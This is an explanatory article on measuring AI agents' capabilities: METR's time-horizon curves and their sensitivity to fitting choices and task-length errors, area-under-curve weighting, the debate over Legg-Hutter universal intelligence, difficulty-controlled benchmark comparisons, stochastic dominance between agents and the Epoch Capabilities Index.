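The logistic curve is a convention, and METR compared it with about ten alternatives. One gives all models the same slope, and it predicted unseen results best. Another multiplies the logistic prediction by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a small chance of failure. METR got the idea from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. A third, based on the Cauchy distribution, approaches 100% much more slowly as tasks get shorter. METR also fitted the logistic curve by least squares, where a failure at a predicted 99.9% adds only about four times as much to the error as one at even odds. Four of the methods, including the rolling average, assume no formula.

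For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models depended less on the method. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. This pattern would be expected if the standard curves are too flat.

METR then tested how well each method predicts unseen results. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the model's results on the missing family. The shared slope predicted best, and several other methods did about equally well as each other, including the ordinary logistic curve and one of the methods without a formula. The data can't do much to decide between these shapes, so the differences between their horizons are part of the uncertainty.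 The bootstrap interval leaves this part out because it uses the same formula every time, but METR found that reasonable choices generally gave horizons inside the interval.

One alternative starts from an idea about why agents fail at long tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of short steps, and at each step the agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, a term from the study of survival times. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length h, its chance on a task twice as long is a half times a half, and in general

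P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The formula has no separate slope parameter, so the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, far more than the 70 minutes in METR's fit for Opus 4.6.

The Weibull curve relaxes the assumption by raising t/h to a power k:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Gus Hamilton explored this curve for METR's data, and METR later included it in its comparison, where it predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve. In this curve's fit for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is again about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which implies a k of about 0.5.

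A falling hazard can come from differences between tasks, even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. Suppose every task had its own constant hazard, high for some and low for others. The agent's average success would fall quickly at first, because it would fail many high-hazard tasks even when they were short, and then slowly, because it would still complete many low-hazard tasks when they were long. A Weibull curve with k below 1 has this shape. The all-or-nothing results described above make this explanation plausible.

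Nguyen and Fithian question another assumption made by all the standard fits, that doubling human time adds the same amount of difficulty anywhere on the scale. They instead estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the results of all 26 models together, using a flexible curve that can never fall. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for the models, and that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

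They tested their curves on task families held out of the fit, and the curves scored better than the logistic baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves and the logistic curves nearly coincided. The correction therefore matters mostly for older models, while the choices METR examined matter most for the newest ones.

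### Errors in the tasks and their lengths

Even with the right formula, the curve would depend on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, removing some tasks and correcting others. METR reports that the new suite and testing software raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of an early version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The larger suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

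A few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. The difference came almost entirely from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had failed one of these tasks on every attempt and solved three others in 25% to 50% of attempts. Opus 4.6 solved the first every time and the other three in 86% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this kind of work, which involves improving a program's performance.

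The task lengths have errors too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. These errors make the 50% horizons of the strongest agents too long. If a dozen tasks all actually take eight hours, the ones listed at 20 hours are those with the largest upward errors, and an agent that solves them gets credit for 20-hour work. The 80% horizons are probably too short, because a long task wrongly listed as short adds failures in a range where the agent otherwise nearly always succeeds.

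METR tried two corrections. The cruder one counted every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. For the other, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated that trend back to zero error. The table shows the effect of this second correction on Opus 4.6. The uncorrected figures are approximate because most are calculated from the percentage changes that METR reports.

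| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, at most 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 15 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 35 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 14 min |

The corrected 50% horizons are much closer together, so errors in task length may account for much of the disagreement between the curves. But the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the lengths already contain, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

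Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR's task lengths come only from successful attempts, and a person who gave up would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the intervals by 14%. METR's downward correction and this upward one can't be combined by adding percentages, because the two analyses model the errors differently. Nobody can yet tell which effect is larger for the newest agents.

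The rate of growth is more certain. The doubling time of the longest horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the task lengths are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the ratios between models' horizons stay the same. But errors that grow with task length could make the rate wrong. This could happen if METR's fastest people tended to work on the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data.

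### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, few tasks in the suite were still too hard for the best models. Cotra reports that of the 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

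METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how public models perform on work that could speed up AI research, and its appendices cover difficulty estimates and diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, when the models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical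 arguments.

Longer tasks provide data for the part of the curve where the old fits had almost none. But if the open-ended tasks are mostly long, an agent's success could fall at the right-hand end because the kind of work changes there. A curve plotted against human time alone would not separate this from the effect of length.

It is also less clear what human time measures at such lengths. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a team could share them out. Debugging a complex system is different, since each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows about the earlier ones. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting many months are closer to the mathematics problems, because teams can divide them into pieces of a few weeks each. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady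 progress on projects of any size, and its curve would stop falling beyond that point. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough may itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would make any project that a team can share out count as shorter.

Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that difficulty might rise much faster or more slowly with human time beyond 30 hours than it does below, and that a logistic fit would not reveal the change. They recommend publishing horizons alongside a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, so that readers can see how much additional capability a longer horizon represents in each range of human times.

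## What the area under the curve measures

People who compare agents usually want a single number for each one rather than a curve. They can report the average score on the benchmark or the area under the curve. Both are weighted sums of the same success rates, but they weight the levels of difficulty differently.

### The weights inside an average score

An average score is the agent's expected result on a task μ that the examiner picks with probability p(μ). Picking a task amounts to picking a difficulty h and then a task at that difficulty, so p(μ) = p(h) · p(μ | h). In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo uses this to group the tasks by difficulty, which gives

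score = Σ p(h) · ψ(h)

Here p(h) is the share of the benchmark's tasks at level h, and ψ(h) is, as before, the height of the curve there. The agent in the earlier example had success rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 at five levels of difficulty, and scored 54% with a fifth of the tasks at each level. With the same curve, it would score 81% if the shares of tasks from easiest to hardest were 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and 27% if those shares were reversed.

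Every benchmark average therefore weights performance at each difficulty h by a function p(h). People who assemble a benchmark without measuring difficulty still set these weights, because they collect more questions at some difficulty levels than at others.

The plain area gives every level a weight of 1. For this agent it is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.7 levels. Dividing by the five levels gives 54% again, which is the average score when a benchmark has equally many tasks at each level. The area is in units of difficulty, which can be levels, bits or hours. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 20 and nothing beyond has twice the area of one that stops at 10.

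### Three weight functions

The formula for a total score on the C-test, the letter-series test, has an adjustable weight:

I = Σ h^e · ψ(h)

If the exponent e is 0, all levels count equally and the total is the plain area. If e is 1, a series of difficulty 14 counts twice as much as one of difficulty 7. Larger exponents give hard series even more weight.

The best-known alternative favours simple tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a definition of intelligence that would apply to any agent, human or machine. They describe each task as an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. An agent's universal intelligence is

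Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and it is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 30-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 20-bit one.

The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to continue with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter consider it part of intelligence to prefer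 the first answer. A measure rewards that preference on average only if it gives simple environments more weight.

The measure is designed to weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. The two can differ, since an intricate maze may have a simple way out. The weight of a difficulty level in the measure is therefore the sum of the weights of all environments at that level.

The choice of weights matters a great deal, even for the one agent above. In the last row of this table, each level has half the weight of the one before. This is the simplest imitation of Legg and Hutter's rule, but it does not calculate Υ.

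| Weights for levels 1 to 5 | Weighted score |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (C-test, e = 1) | 36% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (C-test, e = 0) | 54% |
| 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 (halving) | 84% |

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two agents only if their curves cross.

### The dispute over simplicity weights

One of Hernández-Orallo's two objections to Legg and Hutter's weights is that easy problems count for more than hard ones, while most people's intuition is that hard problems should count for more, or at least no less. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, makes a similar point about complexity. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The exact threshold must depend on how the programs are written, but some threshold always exists, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so must eventually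 shrink toward zero.

The weights don't have to fall quickly, though, as Hernández-Orallo shows by treating complexity as if it were difficulty. Suppose programs are written in 4-bit characters, with one of the 16 characters reserved to mark the end. Adding a character divides the weight of each program by 16, but there are 15 times as many programs of the new length, so the total weight at that length is only a sixteenth lower. With 12-bit characters the drop is one part in 4,096, and the weights are almost equal over any range an examiner could test. The weight of a single environment still halves with each added bit, but the total weight of a level can fall much more slowly.

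Hernández-Orallo also objects that the weights depend on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This limit is useful for long programs, but a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024, and it matters most for short programs, which carry most of the weight. He concludes that a suitable choice of machine can turn the formula into virtually any measure of performance.

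Legg and Hutter partly anticipated both points. They present Υ as a definition, not a test, and they regard the low weight of any one complex task as an advantage. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in almost all the others, including trivial ones. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expect little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple.

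The nearest thing to an empirical reply came before the 2014 objection. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested several learning programs in randomly generated environments. The environments were programs in an extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Random symbols produce long programs less often than short ones, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. In a sample of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. By 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The learning programs scored in the expected order, from a random agent up to the most sophisticated one, and small changes to the language made no qualitative difference.

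This result answers the objection that only trivial environments count, at least for one language. The filter may explain part of the result, because Legg and Veness discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read input or to write output, and very short programs are the most likely to lack one. They also measured program length rather than task difficulty, so an incomprehensible environment could still have been easy to do well in.

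Hutter later agreed with the critics about the reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe Legg-Hutter intelligence as "entirely subjective" because it depends on which reference machine is chosen. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) generalises the formula to allow any non-negative weights and treats the Legg-Hutter measure as one example.

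Hernández-Orallo's alternative only partly solves the problem. He gives every level of difficulty a weight of 1, but a level can contain infinitely many interactive tasks, so the examiner still needs a rule for choosing among them. He prefers a rule that favours simple tasks within each level, using the same 2^−K. The reference machine then affects which tasks represent a level, but no longer affects the level's weight. This seems an improvement, because an examiner can see the weight of each level and argue about it.

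### When a harder benchmark makes a model look worse

The decomposition is useful when a benchmark changes. AI systems soon master many benchmarks, and their maintainers often respond by adding questions that current systems fail. Scores then fall, either because the new mix of questions is harder or because systems trained on it have become worse at some kinds of question.

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separated these two effects. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They measured the difficulty of each picture by how often earlier systems had misclassified it. They then made a harder dataset by combining a random sample of the pictures with an equal number of the hardest remaining ones. They trained one network on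 the ordinary dataset and another on the harder one, and tested each on new pictures drawn from the same mix it was trained on. They also tested the second network on ordinary pictures.

They did this with two designs, a convolutional network, which is well suited to images, and a simpler one. The table gives the accuracy of each on CIFAR-10. For the last column, they reweighted the curve from the harder test to match the ordinary mix of difficulties, without using the network's results on ordinary pictures.

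| Network | Ordinary training and test | Harder training and test | Harder training, ordinary test | Estimate from the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 77.1% | 69.1% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| Simple | 43.2% | 26.6% | 33.8% | 33.6% |

Nearly all of the convolutional network's drop of eight percentage points came from the harder pictures in the test. On ordinary pictures the difference was 0.4 points, less than the normal variation between training runs. A reader who saw only the first two columns would wrongly conclude that the network had become worse. For the simple network, the harder test explains about 7 points of the 17-point drop, and the other 9 or so are a real loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

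The curves also show that, across the datasets in the study, training on harder mixes generally improved accuracy on the hardest one or two of five difficulty bands and reduced it on the easier ones. Average accuracy over either mix doesn't show these gains and losses separately.

The estimates in the last column are accurate because the added pictures were typical of their level of difficulty. In the notation above, p(h) changed but p(μ | h) did not. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also balanced the hard pictures across categories, they changed which pictures represented each level, and the method became less reliable. For the simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the curve predicted 78.8% and the true figure was 75.0%. The method is likely to work even less well on benchmarks of questions written to fool a system, since those questions may be unlike others of the same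 difficulty.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve for such benchmarks, or the area if there is room for only one number. The convolutional network's area fell by only 1.3 points, from 78.5 to 77.2, compared with eight points for its accuracy.

### The area as an average limit

The area can also be interpreted without adding up scores. Suppose that on each occasion an agent solves every task up to some limit of difficulty and fails every harder one, and that this limit varies between occasions. The height of the curve at difficulty h is then the probability that the limit is at least h.

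The agent with success rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 always reaches level 1 and reaches level 2 with a chance of 0.9, so the chance that its limit is exactly 1 is 0.1. In the same way, the chance of a limit of 2 is 0.3, of 3 is 0.4 and of 4 is 0.2. The average limit is

0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.7

This equals the area. The result holds for any curve that never rises and eventually reaches zero. On a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum.

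The curve doesn't show whether the agent's limit varies between attempts or between kinds of task. The limit might be 4 in arithmetic and 2 in translation, for example, so an average of 2.7 doesn't mean that the agent is particularly weak at level 3.

The interpretation fails if the curve rises, because some limits would then have to have negative probabilities. Guessing is also a problem because it keeps the curve above zero at every difficulty level, so the area depends on where the test stops.

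On this view, a 50% time horizon is the agent's median limit, the task length that its limit exceeds half the time, and the area is its mean limit. The mean and median are equal if the distribution of limits is symmetrical, but they can be far apart if it is lopsided. Whether the distribution is lopsided depends on the choice of axis.

### Stretching the axis

Suppose an examiner replaces every difficulty h with a new number g(h) that keeps the tasks in the same order. The heights of the curve do not change, but the area becomes

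∫ ψ(h) · g′(h) dh

where g′(h) is how much the new scale stretches the old one at h. The stretch enters the formula exactly as a weight would. Choosing a scale for difficulty is therefore the same as choosing a weight function, and "equal weights" has a meaning only once the scale is fixed.

Take two agents whose success follows the logistic formula that METR fits to AI agents, with a 50% horizon of two hours. One has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 1.2, so the second agent's success falls more gradually. These are their areas on different axes:

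| Axis | Slope 2 | Slope 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm of time, from one second | 12.8 doublings | 12.8 doublings |
| Time in hours | 3.1 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Time in hours, up to 30 hours | 3.0 hours | 4.7 hours |

On the logarithmic axis, the areas are equal because the differences between the curves cancel out. On a 15-minute task, an eighth of the horizon, the agent with the gentler slope succeeds 92% of the time and the other 98%. On a 16-hour task, eight times the horizon, they succeed 8% and 2% of the time, so the agent with the gentler slope does better by the same six percentage points. The logarithmic axis gives equal width to the regions below and above the horizon. On an axis in hours, the region below the horizon, where that agent does worse, is two hours wide, while the region above, where it does better, has no upper limit.

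For slopes above 1, the area in hours is h₅₀ · (π/β) / sin(π/β), where h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, β is the slope and the angle is in radians. The area grows without limit as β falls toward 1, and it is infinite for slopes of 1 or less. METR's standard fit for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a slope of about 0.6, so on this axis the model's average limit would be infinite. This result is weak evidence about the model because it comes from extending a formula far beyond the tasks anyone has tested, the longest of which takes a person 30 hours. Even in the example, more than half of the 10.5 hours comes from tasks longer than 30 hours.

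A logarithmic axis avoids the infinite areas, but it imposes its own weighting. Going from one second to two counts as much as going from eight hours to 16, while on an axis in hours the second step counts 28,800 times as much. Equal steps in the logarithm are also not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. That range covers nearly four doublings and about 30% of the area in the table, but it would almost vanish on a scale that followed their estimates. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues prefer the area to accuracy, but they also warn that the scale and the binning can change what the area seems to show.

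### The same problem in school tests

Economists have had a similar argument about children's test scores. A scale is ordinal if only the order of its numbers means anything, and it is an interval scale if equal differences between its numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured. Researchers who report that a gap between two groups has grown by five points are assuming an interval scale.

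Bond and Lang (2013) argue in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* that test scores are only ordinal. They rescaled reading scores from two large American surveys of children in plausible ways that preserved the order of the scores. Rescaling reversed the growth of the gap between black and white children in the early school years in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in the other.

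In a hypothetical test, one group's average score rises from 10 to 40 and another's from 20 to 55, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15. If the test reported the square roots of those averages instead, the gap would shrink from 1.3 to 1.1. The second group is ahead at both times on either scale, but whether the first group is catching up depends on the scale.

Claims about AI progress that rest on the area under the curve can depend on the scale used for task difficulty. If one agent's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its area is at least as large on every scale that keeps the tasks in the same order. But changing the scale can change whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's, and which of two agents has the larger area if their curves cross.

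Bond and Lang later responded by tying test scores to adult outcomes, so that a point on the scale stands for something outside the test. An axis in hours of human work does this for some purposes, since an hour of labour has a cost, but that does not make hours a measure of how hard a task is.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tries to give difficulty its own unit with a new version of the C-test. It measures how difficult a series is to continue by the hint that a small language model needs to continue it. The hint is measured in bits, and it contains more bits the less predictable its words are to the model after it has seen the series. As in the original test, Hernández-Orallo adds the logarithm of the running time, which here is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. The difficulty of the series is the lowest total he can find for a hint that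 works. He argues that this makes a ratio scale, one with a true zero, on which a series at 200 bits is twice as difficult as one at 100.

He gave the test to 12 language models and used the 50% point of each fitted curve as the model's ability. For a logistic curve that starts close to 1, this is nearly the same as the area under the curve. When the small model Qwen3-14B set the difficulties, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the models generally succeeded less often on series rated more difficult.

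He also repeated the analysis with two other small models setting the difficulties. He reports where each fitted curve crosses two-thirds and one-third, and the 50% point lies halfway between. For three of the weaker models it comes to roughly this many bits:

| Model tested | Difficulty set by Qwen3-8B | By Qwen3-14B | By Phi-4-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 173 | 110 | 107 |
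| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 121 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 125 | 77 | 98 |

If the small models differed only in the size of their unit, as metres differ from feet, the ratios between them would be the same in every column. GPT-5 nano's ability is fairly stable relative to Claude Haiku 4.5's, at 26% to 44% higher, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ranges from 12% below Claude Haiku 4.5's to 26% above it. Some of this variation may be noise, because each column uses a different set of only 32 to 51 series. For now, though, a model's ability in bits depends on which small model sets the scale, and the order of two models with similar abilities can depend on it too.

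## Why equal areas can hide opposite strengths

Suppose two agents take a test with five levels of difficulty and equally many tasks at each level. Their success rates are:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both agents average 0.50, and both curves have an area of 2.5 levels. But A rarely fails an easy task and never solves a hard one, while B solves about half the tasks at every level. (Assume that guessing earns nothing on these tasks, so that B's 0.4 at level 5 is skill.)

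Unequal weights break the tie. If the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, A's weighted total is 5 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 = 10.4, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 15, gives 0.69.

| Weights for levels 1 to 5 | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The tie also depends on where the test stops. On levels 1 to 3, A averages 0.83 and B 0.57. If there were a sixth level and A still scored 0 and B 0.4, B's area would be 2.9 and A's 2.5. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point in his 2014 note, where one agent can have the higher average over difficulties 1 to 10 but the lower average over 1 to 20.

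### Curves that cross once

The exact weights in the table don't matter much. A scores at least as high as B whenever the weights never rise with difficulty, and at most as high as B whenever they never fall. This holds for any two curves with equal areas that cross once.

Subtracting B's success rates from A's gives +0.4, +0.3, +0.1, −0.4 and −0.4. Because the areas are equal, A's leads must add up to the same total as its deficits, here 0.8.

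Suppose the weights never rise with difficulty, and let w be the weight of level 3, the last level where A is ahead. Every level where A is ahead has a weight of at least w, so A's leads add at least 0.8w to its margin over B. Every level where A is behind has a weight of at most w, so A's deficits subtract at most 0.8w. A therefore can't end up behind B. If the weights never fall with difficulty, A's leads add at most 0.8w and its deficits subtract at least 0.8w, so A can't end up ahead.

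The argument uses only two facts about the agents: the leads and deficits are equal, and all the leads are at easier levels than all the deficits. In symbols, if d(h) is A's success rate minus B's at difficulty h, and the weights w(h) never rise, then

Σ w(h) · d(h) = Σ [w(h) − w] · d(h) ≥ 0

The two sums are equal because the differences d(h) add up to zero. Every term in the second sum is zero or positive, because both factors are zero or positive up to the crossing and zero or negative beyond it. The agents tie only if all the levels where they differ have the same weight.

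The result doesn't cover weights that rise and then fall, which are common because many tests have most of their tasks in the middle of the range. With weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, A leads by 0.51 to 0.50, but with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, B leads by 0.47 to 0.35.

Economists have known this result for decades in a different form. *Playing it Safe* (2023) finds it in work by Karlin and Novikoff (1963), Hammond (1974), Lambert and Hey (1979) and Jewitt (1987), where it helps to explain which gambles cautious people prefer. The two forms are connected by treating the area as an agent's average limit, as in the previous section. A's limit is level 1 with probability 0.1, level 2 with probability 0.3 and level 3 with probability 0.6. B has a 0.4 chance of failing even at level 1 and a 0.4 chance of reaching level 5, with the remaining 0.2 split between levels 2 and 3. Both limits average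 2.5, but B is the riskier gamble. If the weights never rise with difficulty, each further level is worth no more than the one before it. A gambler who values money in that way is averse to risk or indifferent to it, and so has no reason to prefer B.

Half of the result holds even if the areas are unequal. *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (2017) gives a short proof for two gambles whose curves cross once, which requires only that the safer gamble's average be at least as high as the other's. So if A had the larger area, it would still score at least as high as B under all weights that never rise. Under weights that never fall, which agent scored higher would depend on how steeply the weights rose.

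### Curves that cross more than once

Agent C also averages 0.50, but its success rates dip in the middle (0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5). It is ahead of B at levels 1, 4 and 5 and behind at levels 2 and 3, so neither agent can be described simply as better at easy tasks.

Either agent can now lead when the weights never rise from one level to the next. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, B leads C by 0.540 to 0.533. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, level 1 counts for more than half of the total, and C leads B by 0.60 to 0.57.

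There is a simple way to check whether all such weights agree. Any weights that never rise can be built up from blocks that count the first few levels equally and ignore the rest. For example, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 is the sum of five blocks, one counting only level 1, one counting levels 1 and 2, and so on. An agent's score on each block is its running total up to that level:

| Running total up to level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
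| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Agent C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

A's running total is never below B's, so A never scores lower than B under weights that don't rise with difficulty. Economists call this condition on the running totals second-order stochastic dominance. If two curves have equal areas and cross once, one always dominates the other in this sense, but if they cross several times, this may or may not be true. C's running total is above B's at level 1 and below it at levels 3 and 4, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the weights.

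### Dominance

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well at every difficulty and better at some. Its weighted total can't be lower, whatever the weights, because no difficulty level adds less to its total than to the other agent's. Rescaling the difficulty axis doesn't change this, because any increasing rescaling acts like a change of weights.

Two agents can be ranked without choosing weights if and only if one dominates the other. Otherwise, each agent is ahead at some difficulty level, and putting all the weight on that level ranks that agent first.

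The curves also still cross after any increasing rescaling of the difficulty axis, though their areas may no longer be equal. Stretching the hard end gives B the larger area and stretching the easy end gives A the larger area, so the tie depends partly on the choice of scale. In both cases A is still better below the crossing and B above it, because the crossing depends only on how the scale orders and groups the tasks.

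Dominance compares average success at each difficulty level, so the dominated agent may still solve particular tasks that the other fails. The curves could cross if tasks were picked differently within a level or if a different difficulty function regrouped them. In measured curves, chance results in a single bin can also be enough to hide dominance.

It can therefore be useful to measure how far one agent falls short of dominating another. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) does this with violation ratios. A simple version for response curves divides the area where an agent is behind by the total area between the two curves. The ratio is 0 for an agent that dominates and 0.5 for any two different curves with equal areas under them. It is hard to choose a single cut-off for the ratio that ranks many models consistently, so the paper instead compares each model with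 all the others and puts the one with the lowest overall violation first.

### When a total hides nothing

Pairs like A and B cannot occur in the Rasch model. An agent with a higher ability, θ, has a better chance on every task and therefore a higher expected total. Two agents with equal expected totals on the same tasks must therefore have the same θ and the same curve. The same is true of any model in which all agents' curves share one slope and differ only in their position along the difficulty axis.

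A researcher can still fit the Rasch model to results like those of A and B. On a fixed set of tasks, the estimate of θ depends only on how many tasks an agent solved, not which ones, so A and B would get the same ability estimate. If they were the only agents in the data, the model would predict success rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.20 for both. These rates are halfway between the two real curves and match neither. The model assumes that agents with equal totals are alike, so the equal estimates are not evidence that A and B are alike.

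Two agents with equal areas can have opposite strengths if their curves have different slopes. *Distorted stochastic dominance* (2019) covers the logistic case, where two curves with different slopes cross exactly once. If the areas under them are equal, and the difficulty axis is long enough to include the whole fall of both curves, they cross at the difficulty where each agent succeeds half the time. The agent with the steeper curve does better on all easier tasks and worse on all harder ones.

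Most item response models give slopes to tasks but not to agents. A task's slope is its discrimination, and *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes the slope of an agent's curve as its counterpart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used overall score for AI models from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats whole benchmarks in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

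1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, could have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 would then be expected to score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with a capability of 150 would be expected to score 59% and 72%. Which benchmark is harder depends on the model, but the more capable model has the higher expected score on both, as it would on any benchmark. Two models with the same capability have the same expected score on every benchmark.

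Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed, mainly for simplicity, that a single number can describe a model's capability, though they write that this "is of course not the case". The formula still fits fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation in scores on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that combines images with text.

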